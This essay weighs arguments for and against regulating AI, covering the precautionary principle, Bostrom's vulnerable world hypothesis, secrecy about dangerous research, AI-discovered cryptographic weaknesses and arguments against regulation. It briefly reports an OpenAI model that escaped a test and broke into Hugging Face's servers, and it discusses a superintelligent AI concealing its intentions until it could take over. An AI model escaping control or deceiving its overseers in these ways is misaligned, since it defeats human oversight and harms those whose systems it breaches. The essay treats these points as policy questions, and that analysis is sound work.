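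People can still choose a safety target that favours their side. Suppose again that the catastrophe after a ban would kill three million people. An opponent of the ban could set the target at avoiding three million deaths. That target would count against the ban but not the release, and it would be just as consistent. Both sides would then have to defend their targets, because consistency alone wouldn't settle which is better.

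Giving extra weight to irreversible harm is principled, because people can learn from reversible mistakes and correct them. But the rule applies to harms caused by restricting a technology as well as harms caused by allowing it. A patient's death while waiting for a medicine is irreversible, and so is the loss of a democracy that never recovers from its emergency laws. An advocate of an AI ban who counts only the irreversible harms of AI is not applying the rule to the harms a ban could cause.

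LSE's *Risky Business* makes a related repair by limiting the precautionary principle to catastrophic risks that spread, so that it doesn't forbid crossing the road. A pedestrian's death is terrible but doesn't spread to anyone else, which is a relevant difference. The limit would also exclude most misuse of AI, such as a fraudster's emails, but it would include an engineered pandemic if there were good evidence that a model could help cause one.

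### Possibility and probability in arguments about AI

Scott Alexander's essay on open weights, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, includes both kinds of statement. He writes of genocidal bioterrorism that "if it were impossible, we wouldn't be worried about it". This appeals only to possibility. It explains why people worry, but it couldn't justify banning a model any more than banning a virology textbook. Alexander doesn't use it to call for a ban.

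He also writes that "most bioterrorists are very bad at their job", citing Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, in which the median number of deaths from attacks by non-state groups is zero. He doesn't estimate a probability from the list, but someone could. However, the median is a poor guide to catastrophes. If nine attacks killed nobody and a tenth killed a million people, the median would still be zero, but the average would be 100,000.

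An argument from an estimate would also have to include how much harm AI might add. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a novice starts a pandemic that kills ten million people, which makes 100 expected deaths a year. Hong and colleagues' trial estimated that AI multiplied novices' success on a typical laboratory task by 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). If AI multiplied the chance of a pandemic by the same amount, it would add 40 expected deaths a year, with a range from 26 fewer to 162 more. Success on a laboratory task is only a crude proxy for success in an attack, and the other figures are invented. But critics can see which number they dispute, and a better trial could change the estimate of AI's effect.

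The version based on estimates doesn't rule out computing, which does far more good than harm, or publishing ordinary papers, which add very little risk. It might rule out publishing a paper with complete instructions for making a pandemic virus, and most people would accept that conclusion.

Extremely small probabilities can still bring back Pascal's problem. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. If someone assigned that risk to every scientific paper, the rule would forbid any paper expected to save fewer than eight lives. But nobody can tell whether a paper's risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and the paper might also have a one in a billion chance of preventing a pandemic. An estimate that no evidence could change is no more informative than saying the outcome is possible.

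### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret forever or removed all the glass and metal from the world.

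Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law or reliably solve global problems together. There are also a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today.

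One of Bostrom's illustrations is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones, AI scans the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers can send police or a drone. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Someone could use the hypothesis to argue as follows:

1. A future invention may let a small group devastate civilization.
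2. Only near-total surveillance could reliably stop every such group.
3. So governments should introduce near-total surveillance.

This argument would justify near-total surveillance, so it proves too much for anyone who rejects that. It also has the rival-gods problem, because the surveillance might lead to a permanent worldwide tyranny.

Bostrom claims only that his argument gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance", and he warns that surveillance could protect despots and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He writes that the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He considers its truth an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He suggests that people might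 start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories.

Bostrom's critics don't always notice these qualifications. The comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against the hypothesis, include a long argument about whether he recommends the panopticon or only analyses it. The essay's author conceded some sloppy wording but pointed to the summary of policy implications at the top of Bostrom's paper, which states that a general defence against such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". This describes what the defence requires, but is easy to mistake for a recommendation.

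A better objection in the essay is that a state with such powers might not use them to stop pandemics and would probably do more harm than good. Vaccines or protective masks might work instead. One commenter replied that Bostrom's scenario assumes a technology that devastates civilization by default, so masks can't be enough. But that makes surveillance necessary partly by definition, so anyone applying the argument to a real technology has to show that other defences would fail.

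In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to find out in advance which are dangerous. He also argues that totalitarian rule creates would-be destroyers. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, the panopticon could produce more of the people it is supposed to catch.

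How much this matters depends on how many destroyers a catastrophe requires. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a technology might be so powerful that even a few people would be enough. By the same reasoning, doubling their number wouldn't raise the risk much. Ćirković's objection is therefore stronger as a point about the harms of tyranny than about the number of destroyers.

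Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, worries that merely naming a destructive technology can help bring it about, and thinks early warnings about AI inspired some people to found leading AI companies. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear even without drastic changes in government. He takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open basic science should continue for ever, but he wants a replacement that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that the world is becoming vulnerable, and warns of the dangers of relying too much on governance.

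### Waiting for the first foreshock

Even people who accept Bostrom's hypothesis might prefer to wait until a specific danger appears before building a surveillance system. Bostrom doubts that this would work, because the system would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication.

Alexander is more willing to wait. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, and often overreacts. Campaigning for early action therefore uses up a lot of goodwill. He would campaign early only when waiting for the "first foreshock", a smaller disaster that warns of a larger one, would be too late.

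He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, and the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years. Criminal hacking with open-weight models doesn't meet it. Hackers might do billions of dollars of damage, but he expects the government to act long before the internet collapses.

Bioterrorism is the harder case. Alexander expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person might then kill two, after which "the government will go into panic mode and ban everything".

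Alexander's line is principled, because it names no favoured technology and because whether a warning will come in time clearly bears on whether to wait for one. It also gives a sensible result for asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, so waiting for the first deaths was a mistake. But people who didn't know about the delay couldn't have known that asbestos met the condition, and the same could be true of some risks from AI.

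The criterion also doesn't rule out cheap precautions such as smoke alarms, because Alexander is asking which causes deserve a costly political campaign. He doesn't object to policies that are good for other reasons and happen to hinder open models. He says to act early *only* when a warning would come too late, so meeting that condition doesn't automatically justify the panopticon.

It is harder to tell whether he has put each risk on the correct side of the line. His own strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the arrival of a model that doubles the deaths and one that multiplies them by a thousand. If recognizable AI-assisted attacks occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). The rates in this table are invented.

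| Recognizable attacks a year | Chance of no warning in six months | Chance of no warning in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 47% | 22% |
| 4 | 14% | 2% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, so a lower row of the table would apply. But only attacks that investigators can link to AI count as warnings. If AI tripled the number of attacks from 0.5 to 1.5 a year and investigators noticed its role in a third of them, the chance of no warning would be unchanged.

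His second reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention. It might, but a government alarmed about hacking could respond with rules that cover hacking and not biology models.

Panic after the first anthrax death would come too late if an open model that could make attacks a thousand times as deadly had already been released. A US ban could not recall the copies or stop a Chinese company from publishing the next model. Open-weight bioterrorism therefore looks more like a case for early action than Alexander allows, at least for models that tests show are close to that level.

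Bostrom's history of nuclear weapons raises doubt about how reliably governments react to warnings. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was a very clear warning, but the superpowers then built about 70,000 warheads. Governments don't want terrorists to have anthrax, but they wanted nuclear weapons for themselves, as some governments want powerful AI.

That difference also matters for AI takeover, where a warning might come but not be enough. A superintelligence might never reveal itself too soon, but weaker systems could make revealing mistakes first. The OpenAI model that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July may have been a warning of this kind. More such incidents would weaken Alexander's first reason for acting early against takeover. His second reason would still hold, because a warning is of little use if the necessary research takes longer than the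 time left.

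## Arguments for restricting the publication of research

Nobody can unpublish a paper, so people who worry about irreversible harm often want to control what scientists print. Their simplest argument is:

1. Once researchers publish this method, nobody can take it back, and it may help attackers.
2. Authorities should review or withhold any research that nobody can take back and that may help attackers.
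3. So authorities should review or withhold this method.

Much scientific research could help someone cause harm. A paper on how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics could help someone breed a resistant strain. Computer security researchers publish attacks as part of their job. In 1939 physicists reported that uranium atoms can split and release neutrons, which suggested to readers in several countries that an atomic bomb might be possible. If all such research needed official review, most of microbiology, computer security and nuclear physics would need it, so the argument proves too much.

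Publication is a harder comparison case than encryption because most people support it only with exceptions. They think scientists should be free to publish nearly everything, but hardly anyone wants a journal to print complete instructions for making a pandemic virus. An advocate of restriction can therefore agree that ordinary papers should be published and claim that the disputed paper is a rare exception. The critic then has to ask what makes a paper an exception, because replying "then you'd have to ban microbiology" doesn't answer that claim.

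### Three precedents

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. US law treats some nuclear research as "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment of discovery. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how a federal judge blocked the article on the grounds that sufficiently destructive information could end free speech and life itself. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, and the magazine then ran the article. Howard Morland had written it from public sources and interviews, so a determined foreign government could presumably have done the same.

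The NSA had less legal power over cryptography. Its director, Bobby Inman, complained that the government had too little control over work outside the agency and wanted a mandatory review of papers before publication. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) reports that the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that the export rules were unconstitutional when applied to publications. A study group of officials, academics and people from industry then agreed, with one dissenter, on a voluntary review. By 1982 researchers had submitted 25 papers without problems. This is good evidence that a voluntary review needn't stop a field from publishing, but it hardly shows that the review prevented any harm.

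The third dispute was about influenza. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That December a US biosecurity board advised the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The teams revised their papers, and in March 2012 the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers came out within a few months, although Fouchier first had to get an export licence from the Dutch government.

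The information became public in all three disputes, but withholding can work, and successful secrets attract less attention. Mark and Scher cite a case from 1940, when physicists in the United States, under no legal obligation, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantities.

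### When publication helps defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe consider whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They say this depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and can use it, whether publication would help anyone find a solution, whether a good solution is possible, and how hard it would be to get the solution to everyone who needs it. They warn that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about disclosure from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defenders, and that the same can't be assumed for AI.

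A simplified version of their account fits in one line. Let *p* be the chance that attackers get the method if nobody publishes it, and *r* the chance if somebody does. Let *d* be the share of the damage that publication lets defenders prevent. Publishing reduces the expected damage when

*r*(1 − *d*) < *p*.

Suppose a software flaw could cause $100 million of damage, and attackers have a 20% chance of finding it themselves. If the person who discovers it says nothing, the expected damage is $20 million. Publishing guarantees that attackers learn of the flaw, but if defenders then fix enough computers to prevent 95% of the damage, the expected damage falls to $5 million.

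Suppose a paper explains how to make a flu virus more contagious. Attackers have a 1% chance of doing this on their own and a 10% chance with the paper, and the paper helps defenders prevent 30% of the damage. Publication then makes the expected damage seven times as large (0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07, compared with 0.01).

These figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect *d* to be smaller in biology. A software maker can fix a flaw in its program and send the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. Nobody can patch the human immune system this way, and vaccines take much longer than patches. Still, *d* isn't zero. Defenders of the H5N1 papers argued that knowing which mutations to look for would help scientists notice a dangerous strain in poultry before it reached people.

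The account also explains why security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. In the example, attackers would still have only a 20% chance of finding the flaw, and a fix would still prevent 95% of the damage, so the expected damage would be $1 million. This ignores attackers who work out the flaw by studying the fix, which AI has made easier. But if the maker ignores the report, the expected damage returns to $20 million. Many researchers therefore set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it passes.

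### HAWK and the December findings

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Signature schemes let a browser check, for example, that it has reached a bank's real website. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from one researcher. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million.

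Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in full the next month, with demonstration code. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so publication gave criminals nothing they could use, while cryptographers benefited a good deal. Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that verifying an attack like this is extremely easy, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. In another passage, quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is still choosing its next generation of codes.

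In its post, Anthropic also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. A milder version of that problem arose within months. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

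A third case came between these two, on November 30, when Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the US standards meant to replace older cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier, and that it published the papers so that outsiders could check them. The attack would need a large quantum computer, which nobody has. CIRG, a new group of 21 cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to carry it out.

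| Finding | Is the cryptography in use? | Could attackers use the method soon? | Did defenders need the method? | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | No | No | Yes, to decide whether to keep HAWK | The full attack and code |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Yes | No | Yes, to check and improve the standards | The full papers |
| December findings | Yes | Outsiders can't tell | Mostly not, because replacements exist | A warning |

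One possible rule is that researchers should publish a method unless attackers could use it to do serious damage before defenders can protect themselves. If attackers could, researchers should first tell the people who can reduce the damage, and publish once the protection is in place. This rule could justify the decisions about HAWK, the December findings and the November papers. It is therefore better than "publish attacks only on cryptography that nobody uses", which would explain only the first two.

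The companies said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat, and Anthropic said the same about the attack it published in November. The rule therefore justifies the December decision only if the December methods, unlike the November attack, could become practical before people finish replacing the old cryptography, which can take years. That is plausible, since the companies brought their own replacement forward to the first half of 2027. But outsiders can't check it, because the code hasn't been released.

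### The rule applied to ordinary flaws

Ordinary vulnerability disclosure is a good comparison case because the right policy is fairly clear. Most security experts think a researcher who finds a hole in a web browser should tell the maker, allow time for a fix, and then publish. The rule being tested leads to the same conclusion, so it doesn't prove too much in this case.

In their December announcement, though, the companies departed from ordinary practice by setting no date for publishing their methods. A deadline makes less sense when the fix is a worldwide change of cryptography instead of one company's patch, but without a deadline, a temporary secret can easily become permanent.

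OpenAI and Anthropic didn't say which algorithms were weak. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the result as an information vacuum, which people online filled with fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Naming the algorithms would have calmed some of these people and helped engineers decide what to replace first. It would also have shown attackers where to look, when they already knew from the announcement that there was something to find.

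Finally, unlike a browser's maker, the NSA might want to use a weakness before everyone else has fixed it. In this case the NSA publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, which counts against that suspicion. Researchers could also turn to CIRG, which offers advice on how to disclose a break and has members from universities and companies in several countries.

The rule is harder to apply to flaws that nobody can fix cheaply. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded a London court to block a paper about weaknesses in the chips that stop thieves from starting a car without its key. The researchers had warned the chip's maker months earlier, but the fix required replacing chips in millions of cars rather than sending out a patch. Read strictly, the rule might have kept the paper secret until the last of those cars was scrapped. The paper came out in 2015 with one sentence removed. Most people would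 probably accept that kind of compromise when the risk is car theft but not when it is a pandemic virus, so if the rule is to allow indefinite secrecy, "serious damage" has to mean something much worse than car theft.

### Withholding results and restricting research

The NSA is now considering going further. Its ideas include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limiting commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. UNN's *АНБ США готує жорсткі обмеження на роботу з криптографії на базі ШІ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of this work.

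An argument for keeping a result quiet doesn't automatically support either measure. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes caution about disclosing discoveries but distinguishes it from slowing discovery. She says slowing discovery won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but anyone can check her distinction without trusting her. The two companies could warn the government about weaknesses only because they had looked for them.

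Others make the same complaint about the NSA's ideas. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave Americans more exposed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts said such controls would hurt national security.

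This objection is stronger against the clearances than against limits on commercial users. A clearance rule could exclude many of the academics who check the codes everyone relies on, including most foreign ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI already say that they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, so they can hardly object in principle to limits on users. They also need a rule that lets their own staff search for such attacks while blocking a professor who wants to do the same. Justifying that rule by saying that they found an attack first would be special pleading. They could avoid this by letting anyone search who protects the results and reports them, provided that the professor can actually qualify.

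### GPT-2

AI companies have also withheld models in case people misused them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of passable prose. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it released only a small version, along with a paper describing the work. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

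Two graduate students had already released their own copy of the model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had withheld the finished model but described how it worked, so its head start over competent imitators lasted only about six months. That was enough time for researchers to study how well people and software could detect machine-written text. They couldn't produce a fix in that time, because the weakness was readers' frequent inability to tell who wrote something, which a software update can't correct.

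OpenAI overestimated what GPT-2 would do, and people still cite the model as proof that AI companies exaggerate danger. But fraudsters did use its much better successors, so the worry was more premature than foolish. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to the next model, GPT-3, without releasing its weights. The leading companies now publish far less about how they train their best models, though they have commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold this information. A company that cites safety as its reason for secrecy should be willing to share harmless methods with its rivals, even profitable ones.

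### Proposals to classify or prohibit AI research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would go well beyond staged release. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict certain AI research as well as large training runs. Without the restrictions on research, someone could discover how to train an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computing power, which would make the limit on training runs much easier to evade.

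Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which government agencies could classify AI findings, and researchers could publish them only after declassification. Aaron Scher works at MIRI. They compare chips to the material in a nuclear bomb and better algorithms to nuclear science. They suggest the US Atomic Energy Act as a precedent but acknowledge the legal obstacles.

A court would first ask whether the First Amendment protects the research. Mark and Scher think it clearly protects academic work and probably protects commercial work, though perhaps less strongly. They expect it to cover the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, partly because of the Bernstein ruling on encryption code. They don't expect it to cover a model's weights, because people don't read weights to exchange ideas.

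An order forbidding publication would then be what Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, and classifying the material as secret isn't enough to overcome that presumption. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that a court may forbid publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

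They doubt that a speculative risk would pass, even a risk of human extinction. Officials in the *Progressive* case could point to what nuclear weapons had already done, but they won only in a trial court, whose decision doesn't bind other courts. The weaknesses of December 2026 might make a stronger case than most AI research would, because someone could directly use a method for breaking a code. A paper on training models more efficiently does harm only if somebody uses it to build a dangerous model and then misuses or loses control of that model.

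Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher call it an administrative prior restraint, which courts may allow if the rules have clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify any refusal. Courts would also apply a less demanding test if the rules target what models can do and don't single out particular ideas.

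The classic test is strict partly because a looser one would prove too much. If "this might eventually contribute to a disaster" were enough, officials could have suppressed the physics papers of 1939 and many papers since. But constitutional law can't settle whether a restriction would be wise, because a wise policy might be unconstitutional and other countries have different constitutions.

The five checks for a relevant difference give mixed results. A rule against publishing whatever makes AI more capable would fail the second check, which is that the difference must bear on how the harm arises. The rule would cover better cooling for chips, faster ways to multiply matrices, and a good deal of safety research. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell.

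A narrower rule would cover only methods that let a small group build a catastrophically dangerous system without anyone being able to stop it. This rule doesn't single out a favoured case, it addresses the harm directly, and people already accept similar secrecy about nuclear weapons. MIRI also does well on the fifth check, because it applies the rule to itself instead of seeking an exemption. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research unpublished by default.

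The difficulty is the fourth check, evidence that the difference holds now. AI researchers often don't know what a method will lead to, whereas weapons designers know what a bomb design is for. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, but tested it mainly on translation. A reviewer looking for catastrophic methods would almost certainly have approved the paper, and one strict enough to stop it would also have stopped hundreds of harmless papers. Reviewers might do better now that they know more about what makes models capable, but advocates of classification would need to show this, perhaps by having experts judge old papers without knowing what came of them.

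Classification could keep a method from terrorists or a rival state. It would do much less to stop a company from losing control of its own system, because the company already knows the method and fewer outsiders could check its work. Prohibiting the research would address that danger, but the prohibition would have to cover work the company never intended to publish. Advocates of a prohibition therefore have to argue that the research is too dangerous to do at all, and the irreversibility of publication does little to support that argument.

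## The same test applied to arguments against AI regulation

The same test works on arguments against regulation, but the comparison cases are laws that should stay instead of technologies that should be legal. Testing only the arguments for restriction would be an isolated demand for rigor. Someone who does this will find faults only on that side, and may wrongly conclude that the other side reasons better.

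A critic may show that an argument for banning open models would also justify banning encryption, and then add that criminals would ignore a ban on open models anyway. This second objection also proves too much, because it would count against laws on burglary, which burglars ignore.

### "Criminals will ignore the rule"

Policy consultant Brian Williamson wrote for the think tank CEPA in August 2026 that sophisticated attackers will eventually have capable models and "will not be constrained by any regulations". Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that malicious people "can simply ignore licensing requirements".

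If an argument against AI regulation relies on the premise that governments shouldn't make rules that criminals will ignore, it also rules out most criminal law. Laws against burglary are still useful because they deter some people and let the police arrest others.

The premise also leaves out the law-abiding people a rule applies to. A bomber will ignore a rule that buyers of explosives need a licence, but a dealer who wants to stay in business won't sell to him without one. Many AI rules likewise apply to companies. In August the European Union began requiring that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. A swindler who uses a chatbot to fake a romance will ignore this rule, but a bank will comply, so its customers will know when they are talking to an AI.

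A better argument depends on how many people the rule would stop. Suppose 1,000 people would use a model for fraud, and each would cost victims $20,000. A rule makes the model harder to get, and 900 of them switch to another model. The other 100 give up, which saves victims $2 million, so the rule is worthwhile if it costs everyone else less than that. If 990 switch, the rule saves victims only $200,000.

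Williamson also makes this better argument, that restrictions may at best delay determined hackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. The argument is more plausible when the hacker is a foreign spy than when it is a bored teenager.

### "Other countries will build it anyway"

In May 2026 the White House was considering an order on testing new AI models. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, said companies should release models after they have "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA approves medicines in the United States. David Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser until March, objected that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted to strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American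 companies.

Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the leaked draft was voluntary and even ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump postponed it on the day he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The general premise is that a country shouldn't restrict a technology that its rivals will develop regardless. Biological weapons are a good comparison because a rival did develop them. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union later joined a treaty banning them while secretly running a huge weapons programme. Hardly anyone thinks the United States should have restarted its own programme. Some governments have also used chemical weapons after most countries banned them, but that isn't a reason for the others to make nerve gas.

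An opponent of AI regulation can reply that germ weapons were of little use to a country that already had nuclear weapons, whereas advanced AI has great economic and military value. This reply narrows the premise to say that a country shouldn't restrict a technology if falling behind in it would be a serious disadvantage. Nuclear missiles fit that premise well, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers in 1972. Each side could check on the other by using satellites to count missile silos. Satellite images can also show where a large data centre is, but they can't show what model is being trained there.

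Timing matters as well as verification. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner points out that any fixed level of dangerous ability quickly becomes cheaper and more widespread. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb keeps falling. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) thinks export controls at best buy time. He cites a study that found that a 2007 American rule on exports to China reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but also led the affected Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents.

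The repaired argument is that a country shouldn't restrict a valuable technology on its own if rivals will catch up before anyone can make good use of the delay, and that it shouldn't rely on an agreement if nobody can verify compliance.

Sacks's forecast is a weak objection to the draft order by this standard. The order would have given the government access to leading models for 90 days before launch, and officials could have used that time to find and fix weaknesses in American systems. If rivals were six months behind, those 90 days would have been about half the time available before they caught up. The forecast itself held up fairly well, since GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox came in October.

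Some people make the simpler claim that nobody can stop AI. The blogger Tom Bedor, in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, writes that open-source AI is "too powerful, and too difficult to control", and cites encryption as a precedent. But images of child abuse are just as easy to copy as encryption software, and governments are right to ban them even though they can't remove every copy.

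### "Regulate uses, not the technology"

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Ng opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. Ng feared that it would make developers liable if someone used their models to cause enormous harm, such as $500 million of damage. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into blenders, electric cars, dialysis machines or guided bombs. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he argued, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, so there would be fewer guided bombs but also no blenders. He wanted governments to regulate applications instead, and even to ban some, such as certain munitions.

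Writing for the investment firm a16z, Perault (2025) adds in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how companies make it. His example is that no single law regulates how companies build computers. But computers are an unusually favourable example, because governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines.

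A rule against regulating anything except applications would let anyone buy explosives and dangerous pathogens. Ng points out that AI models have vastly more beneficial uses than harmful ones, but so does ammonium nitrate. Nearly all of it is used as fertilizer, yet the European Union bars the general public from buying it in concentrated form because bomb makers also use it.

Ng's guided bomb contains an explosive as well as a motor. Both have many peaceful uses, but governments control the explosive because it makes the bomb deadly. A model that checks spelling is like the motor, while one that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would be more like the explosive, since it would supply the expertise the novice lacked.

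Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will probably follow the patterns of earlier technologies, such as spreading slowly through the economy. They oppose limiting who can have powerful AI (nonproliferation) and prefer strengthening society's ability to limit harm and recover from it (resilience). Their argument doesn't imply that pathogens should be sold openly, because restricting dangerous materials is one of the defences they recommend. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, they also don't object to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

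They write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. This assumes that AI adds little to what people can find by searching. The trials with novices contradict that assumption for biology problems on a computer but do not settle whether it holds for laboratory work.

In May 2026 they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, accepts that precaution is sometimes justified. It describes three features that make a measure extraordinary and harder to justify:

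- It restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

Licensing explosives has the first two features, since it burdens honest dealers before anyone has planted a bomb, but most people accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, because they say only that a policy with such features needs a stronger justification. They also argue that nuclear controls worked fairly well because bomb makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas AI nonproliferation might delay the spread of AI by only a few months. They support screening DNA orders and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They would promote open models only cautiously and be ready to change course.

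Even a16z supports regulating more than the uses of AI. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for model transparency.

A more defensible rule is to regulate at the point where a restriction prevents the most harm relative to the benefit lost. For software that screens job applicants, that usually means regulating how the model is used, because the same model might be harmless in a spelling checker. For a model that a company hosts, Stout would make the company responsible for preventing abuse, because it can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. The case for controlling the technology itself is strongest when a single misuse would be catastrophic, because punishing the culprit afterwards would not undo the harm.

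### "Code is speech"

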